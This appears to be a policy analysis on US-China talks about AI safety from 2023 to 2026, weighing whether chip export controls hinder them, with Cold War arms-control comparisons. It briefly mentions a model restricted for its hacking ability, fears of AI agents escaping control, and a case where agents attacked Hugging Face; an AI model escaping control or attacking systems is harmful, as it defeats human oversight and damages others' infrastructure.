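| Officials, Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | China objected to US restrictions on its AI industry | No second round |
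| Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Xi criticised "small yard, high fence" | New US chip controls in December |
| Trump and Xi, Busan, October 2025 | No AI talks arranged | The main US controls stayed in place | A trade truce |
| Trump and Xi, Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to resume government talks | Not discussed, according to the US trade representative | A session in New York in September |
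| Bessent and He Lifeng, New York, September 2026 | First AI session within the trade talks | No chip measure announced | The Washington summit, days later |
| Trump and Xi, Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | No chip measure among the main outcomes | New restrictions from both sides in October and November |
| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, November 2026 | By the US account, humans must take part in major military decisions | A new US rule took effect the same day | Next meeting due in Miami in December |

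### The talks under Biden

Biden and Xi met outside San Francisco on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Two weeks earlier, at a summit in Britain, both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of serious harm from the most capable models. Press reports before the California meeting had predicted that the leaders would also pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command and autonomous weapons, but they announced no such pledge. Xi agreed to the talks even though, by China's account, he told Biden that Washington was using export controls to contain China's development.

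Officials took six months to arrange the first session. On 14 May 2024, a team from the White House and the State Department met for a day in Geneva with a Chinese delegation led by the foreign ministry's director for North America. An American official had told reporters beforehand that policies to protect US technology were not negotiable, but the Chinese delegation objected to them. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI. Neither government announced a result. After Jake Sullivan visited Beijing that August, China said a second round would follow at a suitable time, but none took place before Biden left office.

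The Geneva session is the strongest evidence on record that anger over chip controls spoils talks about AI safety. China used the session to complain about the controls, and the session produced no results. But the complaint may not have been the reason. An American election was approaching, and the two governments cooperated on AI at the United Nations around the same time. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI in March 2024, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution in July on helping poorer countries develop the technology.

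Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima, where they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. Xi also criticised the US "small yard, high fence" policy there. Sixteen days later the US extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, and China responded with its ban on mineral exports. Neither side withdrew the nuclear commitment, which didn't require either to give anything up.

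### The gap in 2025

The two governments held no official AI talks in 2025. Washington's lack of interest explains this better than the December 2024 export rules or the April 2025 block on Nvidia's H20 chip. At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and safe AI that the United States refused to sign. According to the Chinese account of the October meeting in Busan, Xi named AI as a field with good prospects for cooperation. Meanwhile, the Trump administration was removing AI rules at home and fighting a tariff war.

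Beijing risked little by making these statements, and nobody tested them by proposing a meeting. But Beijing brought up AI cooperation itself while most of the chip controls remained, so it probably had not made relief from them a condition for talks.

### How Mythos changed the diplomacy

About five weeks before Trump flew to Beijing, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. In the DigiChina forum on the summit, Lizzi C. Lee credits the model with part of the momentum for AI safety talks. She writes that discussion of AI risk had been "feel-good governance language" until Mythos gave officials specific cyber weaknesses to worry about.

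China had first suspected a pretext for denying it access, then begun to fear for its own networks. Paul Triolo, writing in the same forum, sees a similar change in Washington. He argues that the response should include crisis channels and joint defence as well as export controls, and that the United States should consider giving China some protection from such models for defensive purposes. This would go well beyond anything the two governments have announced, and would be awkward for a company whose case for a lead depends on denying China its best models.

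The summit produced little. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, Trump's remarks afterwards suggested the leaders had said almost nothing about AI beyond cooperating on shared safety standards. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said they had not discussed chip export controls. China announced a government dialogue on AI but gave no date, and about a week later the United States had not issued a matching statement.

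Trump also admitted, unusually, that the US hacks China. When reporters asked whether he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, he said Xi had talked about American attacks on China, and added, "what they do, we do too". Two governments that hack each other will find it easier to agree about criminals and runaway software than about what their own agencies do, and their later agenda reflected this.

Mythos is also the best evidence in the record for Bessent's claim that China talks because America leads. Beijing took a stronger interest in AI safety after an American company built something that China lacked and might not get. Chip controls may have helped create that gap by limiting what Chinese developers could train. But Beijing was reacting to a demonstrated danger to its telecoms and logistics, and a Chinese Mythos would presumably have alarmed Washington just as much. The American advantage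 also led to nothing more than a meeting with China.

Interest in talks continued over the summer. On 24 July, after reports that Trump expected to discuss AI with Xi, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was willing to carry out the two leaders' consensus on AI, according to Beijing News' *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026). Some former American officials also wanted the talks, arguing that discussing safety would give Washington insight into Chinese advances and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). On this view, talks have some value even if they produce no agreement, because each side learns what the other is worried about.

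### The dialogue and the incident channel

The first formal session took place in New York on 20 September 2026, as part of a round of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, opposite Bessent and Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence at the end. China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The AI talks had moved from the diplomats and national security officials who ran the Geneva session to the officials who negotiate tariffs.

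Describing the plans to CNBC afterwards, Bessent said he wanted an emergency hotline and shared protocols on the main dangers, including AI agents that escape control and non-state hackers, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). Mythos had already raised fears of runaway AI, and by September there had been an actual case, in which agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible for the attack. He also said the laboratories could slow their research whenever they liked.

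Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's text has "in November 2026".

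Neither text defines "incident." Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain. If a hotline has no such rules, each government has to decide during an emergency how much to admit to its rival.

Some Chinese officials apparently wanted to settle this. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account with links to the state broadcaster, cited a person connected with the Chinese negotiators who said that time had been very short in September and that both countries planned to take up specifics in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* set out an agenda:

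- Agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, starting with what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control.
- Decide which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to.
- Bring more countries into discussions of AI governance.

The reporting rules are the most demanding part. A government would have to disclose failures at its own companies by a deadline, possibly before it understood them, and would face some consequence if it didn't. This goes further than anything Washington has publicly proposed for the channel. The proposal comes from a commentary, not a formal Chinese offer, but it suggests that Beijing's interest was more than ceremonial.

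Neither government pulled out of the dialogue in October, when Washington told civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI and Beijing published its draft export controls.

### Three days before Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he hoped the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would produce an exchange of best practices as well as the alert channel, The Straits Times reported. The exchange would cover testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. Two days later the state newspaper China Daily published an editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), that supported the dialogue and accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China.

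The US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November.

The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction (the use of American law to control business abroad) and promised "necessary steps" in response, Xinhua reported. China's commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures. The rule took legal effect on 19 November, the same day Xi and Trump met for an hour. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng.

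The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention chips. Xi instead warned about Taiwan, telling the United States to do the right thing and avoid "major disruptions" to the relationship. This fits the pattern since 2022, in which disputes over Taiwan have endangered talks more than chip rules have.

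Beijing's restraint contrasts with October 2025, when it announced rare earth controls soon after an American blacklist rule. Two days after Shenzhen, the Reuters analysis still described retaliation only as something China had vowed. Governments can also retaliate without announcing it. Rare earth shipments remained far below their level before the 2025 trade war escalated, and apart from soybeans, China had made only a fraction of the farm purchases it had promised. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that Beijing had learned to keep its promises "step by step". A chip rule could therefore lead China to hold back minerals or farm purchases without disturbing the AI talks.

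### Whether China agreed to a military pledge

Bessent announced the main AI result on 20 November, after returning to the United States. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he welcomed the new chip restrictions and said American laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. He saw no conflict because he considered the pledge unrelated to competition.

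His descriptions of the pledge differ in scope. In one, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A commander who ordered an attack but let drones choose the targets would satisfy the second description but not the first. Neither government has published a text that shows which one the leaders meant.

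The Chinese readout contains neither version. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This general statement doesn't mention armed forces, and the readout doesn't say that Trump agreed to it.

China may have accepted the military pledge in conversation and left it out of its readout, which also omitted the trade truce, rare earths and farm purchases. Or Bessent may have made a general remark by Xi sound more specific. There is a small precedent for the second explanation. In September the White House announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and kept using "artificial intelligence" in the same answer (Zhao, 2026, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*). Until Beijing confirms the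 pledge, it is best treated as an American account of an oral understanding. The Lima commitment on nuclear weapons covered less, but both governments put it in writing.

A confirmed pledge would still be a modest advance. In 2024 China declined to endorse a document on military AI that about 60 countries supported at a conference in Seoul, so agreement with Washington would be new. But Pentagon policy already requires human judgement over the use of force, and neither government has said it wants AI to start major operations on its own. The pledge also includes no inspections, and an outsider could hardly tell whether a person had made a decision or just approved what a machine recommended.

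### Whether the November session took place

The dialogue was supposed to meet again in November, and Bessent had said that senior officials would hold AI talks in Shenzhen. Neither government appears to have reported a session by early December. The Chinese readout does not mention one, and Bessent's interview covers what the two presidents agreed. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for that month.

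Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. The session may also have been delayed because there was too much else to do. Trump and Xi had an hour for trade, Iran, Taiwan and AI, and they also held a three-way summit with Vladimir Putin. It is also unclear whether the incident channel is working. In his 10 November speech, Bessent still described it only as something the two sides had agreed to establish, as it had been in September, and nobody has since announced that it is in operation.

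If Beijing postponed the session because of the remote-access rule, that would be the clearest case yet of chip controls damaging AI diplomacy. The rule came at a bad time, three days before the summit and in the same month the session was due. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and a session around then would suggest that any damage was slight.

Gilad Abiri, the law professor who had warned that competition undermines safety rules in both countries, argued in the Caixin article that the next subject for talks should be what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent had promised an exchange on pre-release testing, but neither his account of Shenzhen nor China's mentions one.

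### What the record can prove about chip controls

China has discussed AI while Washington restricted its access to chips, which refutes the simplest version of the critics' argument. It agreed to talks a month after the October 2023 revision of the export controls, and its president met Trump on the day the remote-access rule took effect. The record is much weaker evidence about agreements that are harder to reach, because several explanations fit it equally well.

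| Claim | What should follow if it is true | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip controls stop AI talks | China refuses or cancels meetings after new rules | China kept the leaders' meetings in 2023 and 2026; the November 2026 session is unclear |
| Chip controls stop only costly agreements | Talks continue but produce no limits or inspections | This is what happened |
| Washington does not want costly agreements | Talks continue but produce no limits or inspections | This is what happened |
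| A US lead wins Chinese concessions | China accepts more demanding terms | Little change between 2024 and 2026 |

Everything the two governments have agreed so far demands little of them. A dialogue takes up officials' time, and the nuclear commitment restated existing policy. The incident channel would demand much more only if it came with reporting rules like those Yuyuan Tantian described. None of the agreements limits what either country may build or lets one inspect the other. Of the possible agreements set out at the start, the two countries have reached regular talks and a joint pledge. They have promised a warning channel, and their discussions of shared testing have had no visible results.

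Neither government is publicly known to have proposed a cap on training runs to the other, so there is no known Chinese refusal to attribute to distrust over chips. Trump's reluctance to accept new guardrails would have been enough to keep limits off the agenda even if Beijing had trusted him completely. To find out whether export controls are an obstacle to an agreement, Washington would have to make a serious offer and see what China asked for in return.

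The record offers no more support to supporters of a US lead. The United States was ahead at all of these meetings, yet it got roughly the same kind of commitment from China in 2026 as in 2024. Supporters can fairly reply that the lead was only months long and that Washington never tried to use it to win limits, but this means the leverage they describe remains untested.

The timing of the talks partly fits the view that chip controls undercut them, but there are too few cases to draw a conclusion about cause, and a change of president and a trade war came in the middle of them. Washington tightened the controls in December 2024, and no AI talks took place in 2025. It approved sales of the H200 chip in December 2025, and the two governments agreed to resume talks five months later. It tightened the controls again in November 2026, and the session due that month apparently did not happen.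 However, China agreed to talks in 2023 right after a tightening, and the Geneva talks had stalled well before the December 2024 rules. When talks resumed in 2026, no H200s had reached their Chinese buyers.

### Other reasons for the talks

The trade truce probably explains more of the timing of the AI talks than chip policy does. The two governments held no AI talks during the tariff war of 2025, and every AI meeting of 2026 took place while the truce was in force. The New York session was part of the trade talks, and at the Washington summit the leaders extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. If the truce collapsed, the same officials would return to fighting over tariffs, and the AI dialogue might end even if the US didn't change its chip rules.

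Trump and Xi also had personal reasons to make their meetings look successful. Trump's party had lost Congress in the November midterm elections, and he praised his "very special relationship" with Xi. Hosting both Trump and Putin gave Xi a chance to appear as a world statesman. A dialogue on AI is easy to announce at such a summit. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw September's crisis mechanisms as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two men. What happened to the November session remains unexplained, which suggests that this attempt has not yet fully succeeded.

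A less friendly explanation is that Beijing uses talks to gain time. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist at Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University, told Reuters that the summits had achieved Xi's goal, "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". If he is right, new chip controls will not stop China from attending talks, because talking suits it while its own chip industry grows. But its attendance would not suggest that it might accept limits. This explanation applies Jervis's deterrence model to diplomacy. Kuo, as a Taiwanese scholar, has obvious reasons to suspect Beijing. Yuyuan Tantian's demand for reporting deadlines and penalties also counts somewhat against his explanation, since a government that only wanted delay would have little reason to encourage talk of binding rules.

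Of these explanations, only Mythos accounts for the subject of the talks. The truce and the leaders' interest in good summits made some kind of talks likely, but could as easily have led to another dialogue on agriculture. Fear of AI-run cyberattacks is the most likely reason the governments chose a channel for AI incidents.

### What might have happened without the controls

Without chip controls, the Chinese delegation in Geneva would have had less to complain about, and Xi would have had one less grievance against Biden. But Beijing would probably still have suspended nuclear arms talks over Taiwan in July 2024, and Trump would still have started a tariff war in 2025. Because his White House was so opposed to AI rules at home, it probably would not have sought strict ones with China.

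The effect on the technology is harder to guess. With more American chips, a Chinese company might have built its own model like Mythos by 2026. Beijing would then have worried less about being excluded, while Washington would have worried more about being attacked. Both might have wanted a deal badly because they were equally exposed, or both might have sped up AI development. The US-China record doesn't show which would have happened, because China has never had models this dangerous and free access to chips at the same time.

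Talks on other subjects at the same summits offer a rough comparison, because the chip controls were in force then too. In Busan in 2025, Trump halved a fentanyl-related tariff in return for Chinese action against trade in the drug. By September 2026, China had moved to control exports of two more chemicals used to make fentanyl. That month, the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

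The chemical controls are more demanding than anything the two countries have agreed on AI, because they require Chinese officials to restrict Chinese companies. Fentanyl is a much easier subject than AI, since limits on a few chemicals do not affect which country is stronger. But the example shows that Beijing will restrict its own industry, even with the chip controls in place, when Washington makes a specific request and offers something in return. On AI, the United States has publicly asked for little beyond talks and alerts, and has offered nothing in exchange.

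## What earlier arms control shows about bargaining from a lead

The United States has not tried to use its lead in AI to win limits from China, but it spent more than 40 years bargaining with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons. Three of those negotiations are a useful test of bargaining from a lead because the balance of power was different each time.

| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1969–72 | NATO's missile decision and INF Treaty, 1979–87 |
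| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who led | The United States, which had the only atomic bombs | Neither, by much | Neither overall; the Soviet Union in medium-range missiles on land |
| The Western offer | To give up the bombs once an international authority controlled all dangerous nuclear work | Limits on missile defence in return for a halt to the Soviet missile build-up | To limit or cancel new US missiles in Europe if Moscow cut its own |
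| What Moscow feared | A lasting American monopoly, and foreign inspectors | Defences that could blunt a Soviet strike | Missiles in West Germany that could hit Soviet targets within minutes |
| What they signed | Nothing | A limit of two missile defence sites each, and a five-year freeze on missile launchers | A ban on land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States at the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Violators would face swift punishment, and no great power could use its UN veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the controls were working, according to his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

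The order of these steps was a serious problem for Moscow, because one of the authority's first tasks would be to survey uranium supplies. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only leverage was American ignorance of its research and its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to learn about both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could collect the information and then leave, having given up little.

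The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse five days later. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Each government asked the other to take the first big risk. On 30 December the commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped it.

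A fairer offer would probably have failed too. Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov denounced the plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly, but Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build his own bomb. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building one, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that only very different circumstances could have produced a deal, such as rough parity between the two powers, which would have made equal terms easier to find.

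The US atomic monopoly gave Washington less leverage than some officials had hoped. Secretary of State James Byrnes turned to international control in late 1945 after finding that the bomb was not helping him in other negotiations with Moscow. The monopoly also made a deal seem less urgent, since many officials expected to stay ahead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart in 1948, the year before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

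This fits the bargaining model, in which a country that is far ahead turns down equal terms. It also shows that the leader can badly misjudge how long its lead will last.

### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, the Soviet Union was quickly adding long-range missiles. The United States had stopped adding missiles but was preparing to put several warheads on each. It also planned Safeguard, a system of anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) at up to 12 sites. ABMs shoot down incoming missiles, so each side feared that the other's defences would weaken its ability to retaliate.

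Moscow wanted to limit only ABMs. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger insisted on limiting offensive missiles too, and used Safeguard as their bargaining chip. Kissinger broke the deadlock through secret talks with the Soviet ambassador, as Garrity and Mahan describe in *Nixon and Arms Control*. In January 1971 he offered to accept an ABM agreement if Moscow stopped building new long-range missiles. Soviet leaders agreed in principle within weeks, and the two countries signed both agreements in May 1972. The freeze left them with roughly equal numbers of missile launchers (Cameron 2020).

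Of the three cases, this one best supports bargaining with chip controls. Nixon traded a programme the Soviets feared for a halt to part of their build-up. The programme had barely survived the Senate, where the vice president had to break a 50–50 tie over its first phase in August 1969. Kissinger privately admitted that he had "no military rationale" for the sites that would protect American missiles (Burr, 2001, *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*). A bargaining chip can evidently work even if its owner doesn't value it much, as long as the other side does.

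But Nixon was willing to give most of Safeguard up, which advocates of permanent chip controls are not.

Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, accepted tight ABM limits when they thought Congress would fund no more than two sites. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) recounts that when senators later seemed willing to fund more, the Pentagon asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. Negotiators argued over the new demand for most of a year. Moscow held out for equal numbers, and Nixon and Kissinger concluded that it would accept nothing else.

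The same officials had insisted on a clause that let either country withdraw. President George W. Bush used it in December 2001, after American missile defence had improved and Russia had refused to loosen the limits. This is a mild version of Fearon's commitment problem, though the treaty had lasted almost 30 years.

### NATO's 1979 decision and the INF Treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. On 12 December 1979 NATO decided to put 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983 and to offer Moscow talks in the meantime. This "dual-track" decision is the best-known example of building up to negotiate, although NATO was trying to remove a Soviet advantage rather than exploit one of its own.

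For several years the decision produced no agreement. In November 1981 President Reagan proposed that neither side have any such missiles. Moscow refused the proposal, under which it would have had to scrap missiles already in the field while NATO only cancelled a planned deployment. On 23 November 1983, the day after West Germany's parliament approved the deployment, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. The two governments agreed in January 1985 to start new talks, and in December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850. The treaty's terms were close to what Reagan had proposed in 1981.

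Historians disagree about what changed Moscow's mind. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the US delegation at the SALT talks, argued in *The Great Transition* (1994) that Gorbachev's new ideas about security did more than Reagan's build-up to end the Cold War. Richard Pipes, a historian who had advised Reagan on the Soviet Union, replied in *Foreign Affairs* that the hard-liners had been right. Maurer, in *Future European Contributions to Arms Control*, takes a similar view of arms control in general, arguing that military competition gets rivals to negotiate seriously, make real concessions and keep their agreements.

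The timing partly supports each side. Western pressure can explain why Moscow agreed to return to talks two months before Gorbachev took power, when its walkout had clearly failed to stop the deployment. But the same pressure had led to that walkout in 1983, and the Soviet Union accepted the unequal cuts only under Gorbachev.

He also changed the Soviet position on inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, draw on memoirs and records of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top body. They find that Soviet political leaders came to think their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman has since argued in a book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

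Reagan's space-based missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, complicates the case for pressure. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, thought its best use was as a bargaining chip, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Reagan refused to trade it. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev demanded that the programme stay in the laboratory, and the summit ended without a deal. The INF Treaty became possible after February 1987, when Gorbachev stopped making it depend on missile defence. His concern about the programme may have made him keener to negotiate, but tying the treaty to it delayed an agreement.

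The most likely explanation is that NATO's missiles gave the West something to trade and Gorbachev decided the trade was worth making. US pressure on China may likewise work only if a leader in Beijing is willing to respond to it, and Washington cannot choose when such a leader takes power.

### CoCom and the treaties

The United States and its allies restricted sales of computers, electronics and advanced machine tools to the Soviet bloc throughout these negotiations. They did so through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they ran from 1949 to 1994. The controls did not prevent SALT I or the INF Treaty. In 1987, negotiators were finishing the INF Treaty amid an uproar in Washington over a Japanese company's illegal sale of machine tools that could help the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers.

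Arms talks survived other economic disputes. In January 1975 the Soviet Union abandoned a trade agreement with the United States because Congress had tied it to freer Soviet emigration, but negotiations on a second SALT treaty continued.

CoCom therefore counts against the idea that denying a rival technology makes arms control impossible. It is weaker evidence that chip controls do no harm, because CoCom predated all the treaties, so nobody can compare Soviet behaviour with and without it. It also mostly covered different goods from the ones the treaties limited, since the Soviet Union built its own missiles. An agreement on AI training, by contrast, would apply to the same chips that the US refuses to sell.

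### Inspection and security

Coe and Vaynman offer a general explanation of why rivals so rarely limit their arms. Inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting country gains a military advantage. If no inspections can do both, the rivals won't reach a deal.

Their model starts with a country that could arm in secret while a rival watches from outside. Suppose that:

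- S is the value that the deal saves the two countries.
- G is what the cheat would gain if it succeeded.
- k is the cost of an attempt.
- λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds.
- τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.

Leaving out a small discount for delay, a deal can hold without inspectors if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is what the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Monitoring has to be better when secret work can succeed faster. For illustration, suppose S is 20, G is 50 and k is 1. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the rival needs to detect only about 11 percent of unfinished attempts. If the chance is 30 percent, it needs to detect about 57 percent.

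Inspectors can make violations easier to detect, but they may also learn where to attack or how weak a country is. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars partly because they would have exposed its low stocks of war material. Britain, the United States and Japan could limit battleships without inspectors because the ships took years to build, usually in plain view. The powers never agreed on limits for military aircraft because a factory making civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers.

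The theory also explains much of the nuclear record. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but a similar one succeeded in SALT I because satellites could by then count missile silos. The INF Treaty needed inspectors because satellites could not reliably follow the mobile missiles it covered. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They later proposed to monitor one missile factory with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

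Coe and Vaynman's theory doesn't fully explain the Soviet change of mind about inspections, which was partly political. Stalin would probably have rejected even harmless inspectors. But the theory does identify a problem with bargaining from a lead. Inspections could reveal the weaknesses of the country that is behind, and the leader has more secrets worth stealing. In AI, China might not want Americans to learn how few good chips it has, and American companies would worry about having their algorithms stolen.

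### Arms control as competition

Maurer (2018) argues in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* that states use arms control to gain an advantage as well as to reduce danger. A country can seek stricter limits for its rival than for itself, or equal limits on weapons that its rival is better at making. He says that early American proposals such as the Baruch Plan failed because they were too obviously meant to gain an advantage. Parity let Washington offer terms that looked fair but still favoured it.

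The INF Treaty banned missiles on land but allowed them on ships and aircraft, where the United States was stronger. SALT I limited launchers while American engineers kept improving accuracy and adding warheads. In the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, the Soviet Union agreed to scrap half of its heavy missiles, a type the United States did not have.

American records support Maurer's account of what officials in Washington wanted. They contain less evidence of why Moscow agreed, and he acknowledges that the Soviet evidence is thin. The 1991 treaty is a particularly poor test of American pressure, because the Soviet Union collapsed less than five months after signing it.

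A country in the lead can sometimes get unequal terms if it concedes something else in return. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a limit of six tons of battleships for every ten American tons. In return, the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which made Japan more secure close to home. The treaty held back battleship building for over a decade, until Japan abandoned the limits. A similar deal with China might combine a cap that preserved some American lead with concessions on chips or trade.

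Maurer's first rule for negotiators is to avoid limiting technologies in which the United States has a decisive advantage, according to NPEC's *Making Arms Control Competitive Again*. Applied to AI, the rule would keep the most capable models out of any agreement for as long as America was well ahead. That makes sense if the main danger is China, but if it is losing control of the technology, the rule would exempt the systems that most need limits, including those in American laboratories.

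### The bias in famous cases

These cases are famous partly because they were dramatic, and two of the three ended in treaties. Most rivalries produce no arms control, so a study of well-known treaties can show what accompanied success but not how often the same conditions led to failure. The Senate never approved the second SALT treaty, for instance, despite parity between the two sides.

All three also involve the same two countries and the same kind of weapon. A War on the Rocks analysis of a wider range of agreements found that states have reached them in tense periods as well as calm ones. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against putting much weight on how the Baruch Plan ended, because it is a single case. They look instead at how officials formed their beliefs and made decisions, which is a better use of any of these cases.

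### What carries over to AI

The United States and the Soviet Union reached small agreements before they had nuclear parity. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline, although the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads. The planned US-China channel for AI incidents would be a similarly small step. The larger agreements came when the two sides were more evenly matched, or when one side's leader was willing to accept unequal cuts.

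The order of steps should matter for AI too. A proposal that made China declare all its chips before the United States gave up anything would repeat a weakness of the Baruch Plan. Both countries could instead declare their chips at the same time, or Washington could release some chips first.

Other lessons from earlier arms control apply less well to AI. Satellites can count missile silos but not copies of an AI model. In this respect AI is more like the aircraft of the 1930s than the battleships. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general difficulty states face in restricting a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones.

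Reagan also agreed to destroy missiles that his own government owned, whereas private companies own most of the leading American AI systems. Nixon's trouble with Safeguard suggests how much Congress could affect the negotiations, even before it had to approve a treaty.

Parity may be less reassuring in AI than it was in nuclear weapons. Extra warheads added little once each superpower could retaliate after any attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would likewise stop being useful.

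Time is another difference. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate, about four times as long as the present American lead in AI, and the INF Treaty took six years from the first formal talks. The lead could disappear or become much larger during an AI negotiation of either length. A partial solution is an interim agreement like the 1972 freeze on missile launchers, which the two governments meant to replace within five years. An AI agreement might have to expire much sooner, with talks on its successor starting almost as soon as it was signed.
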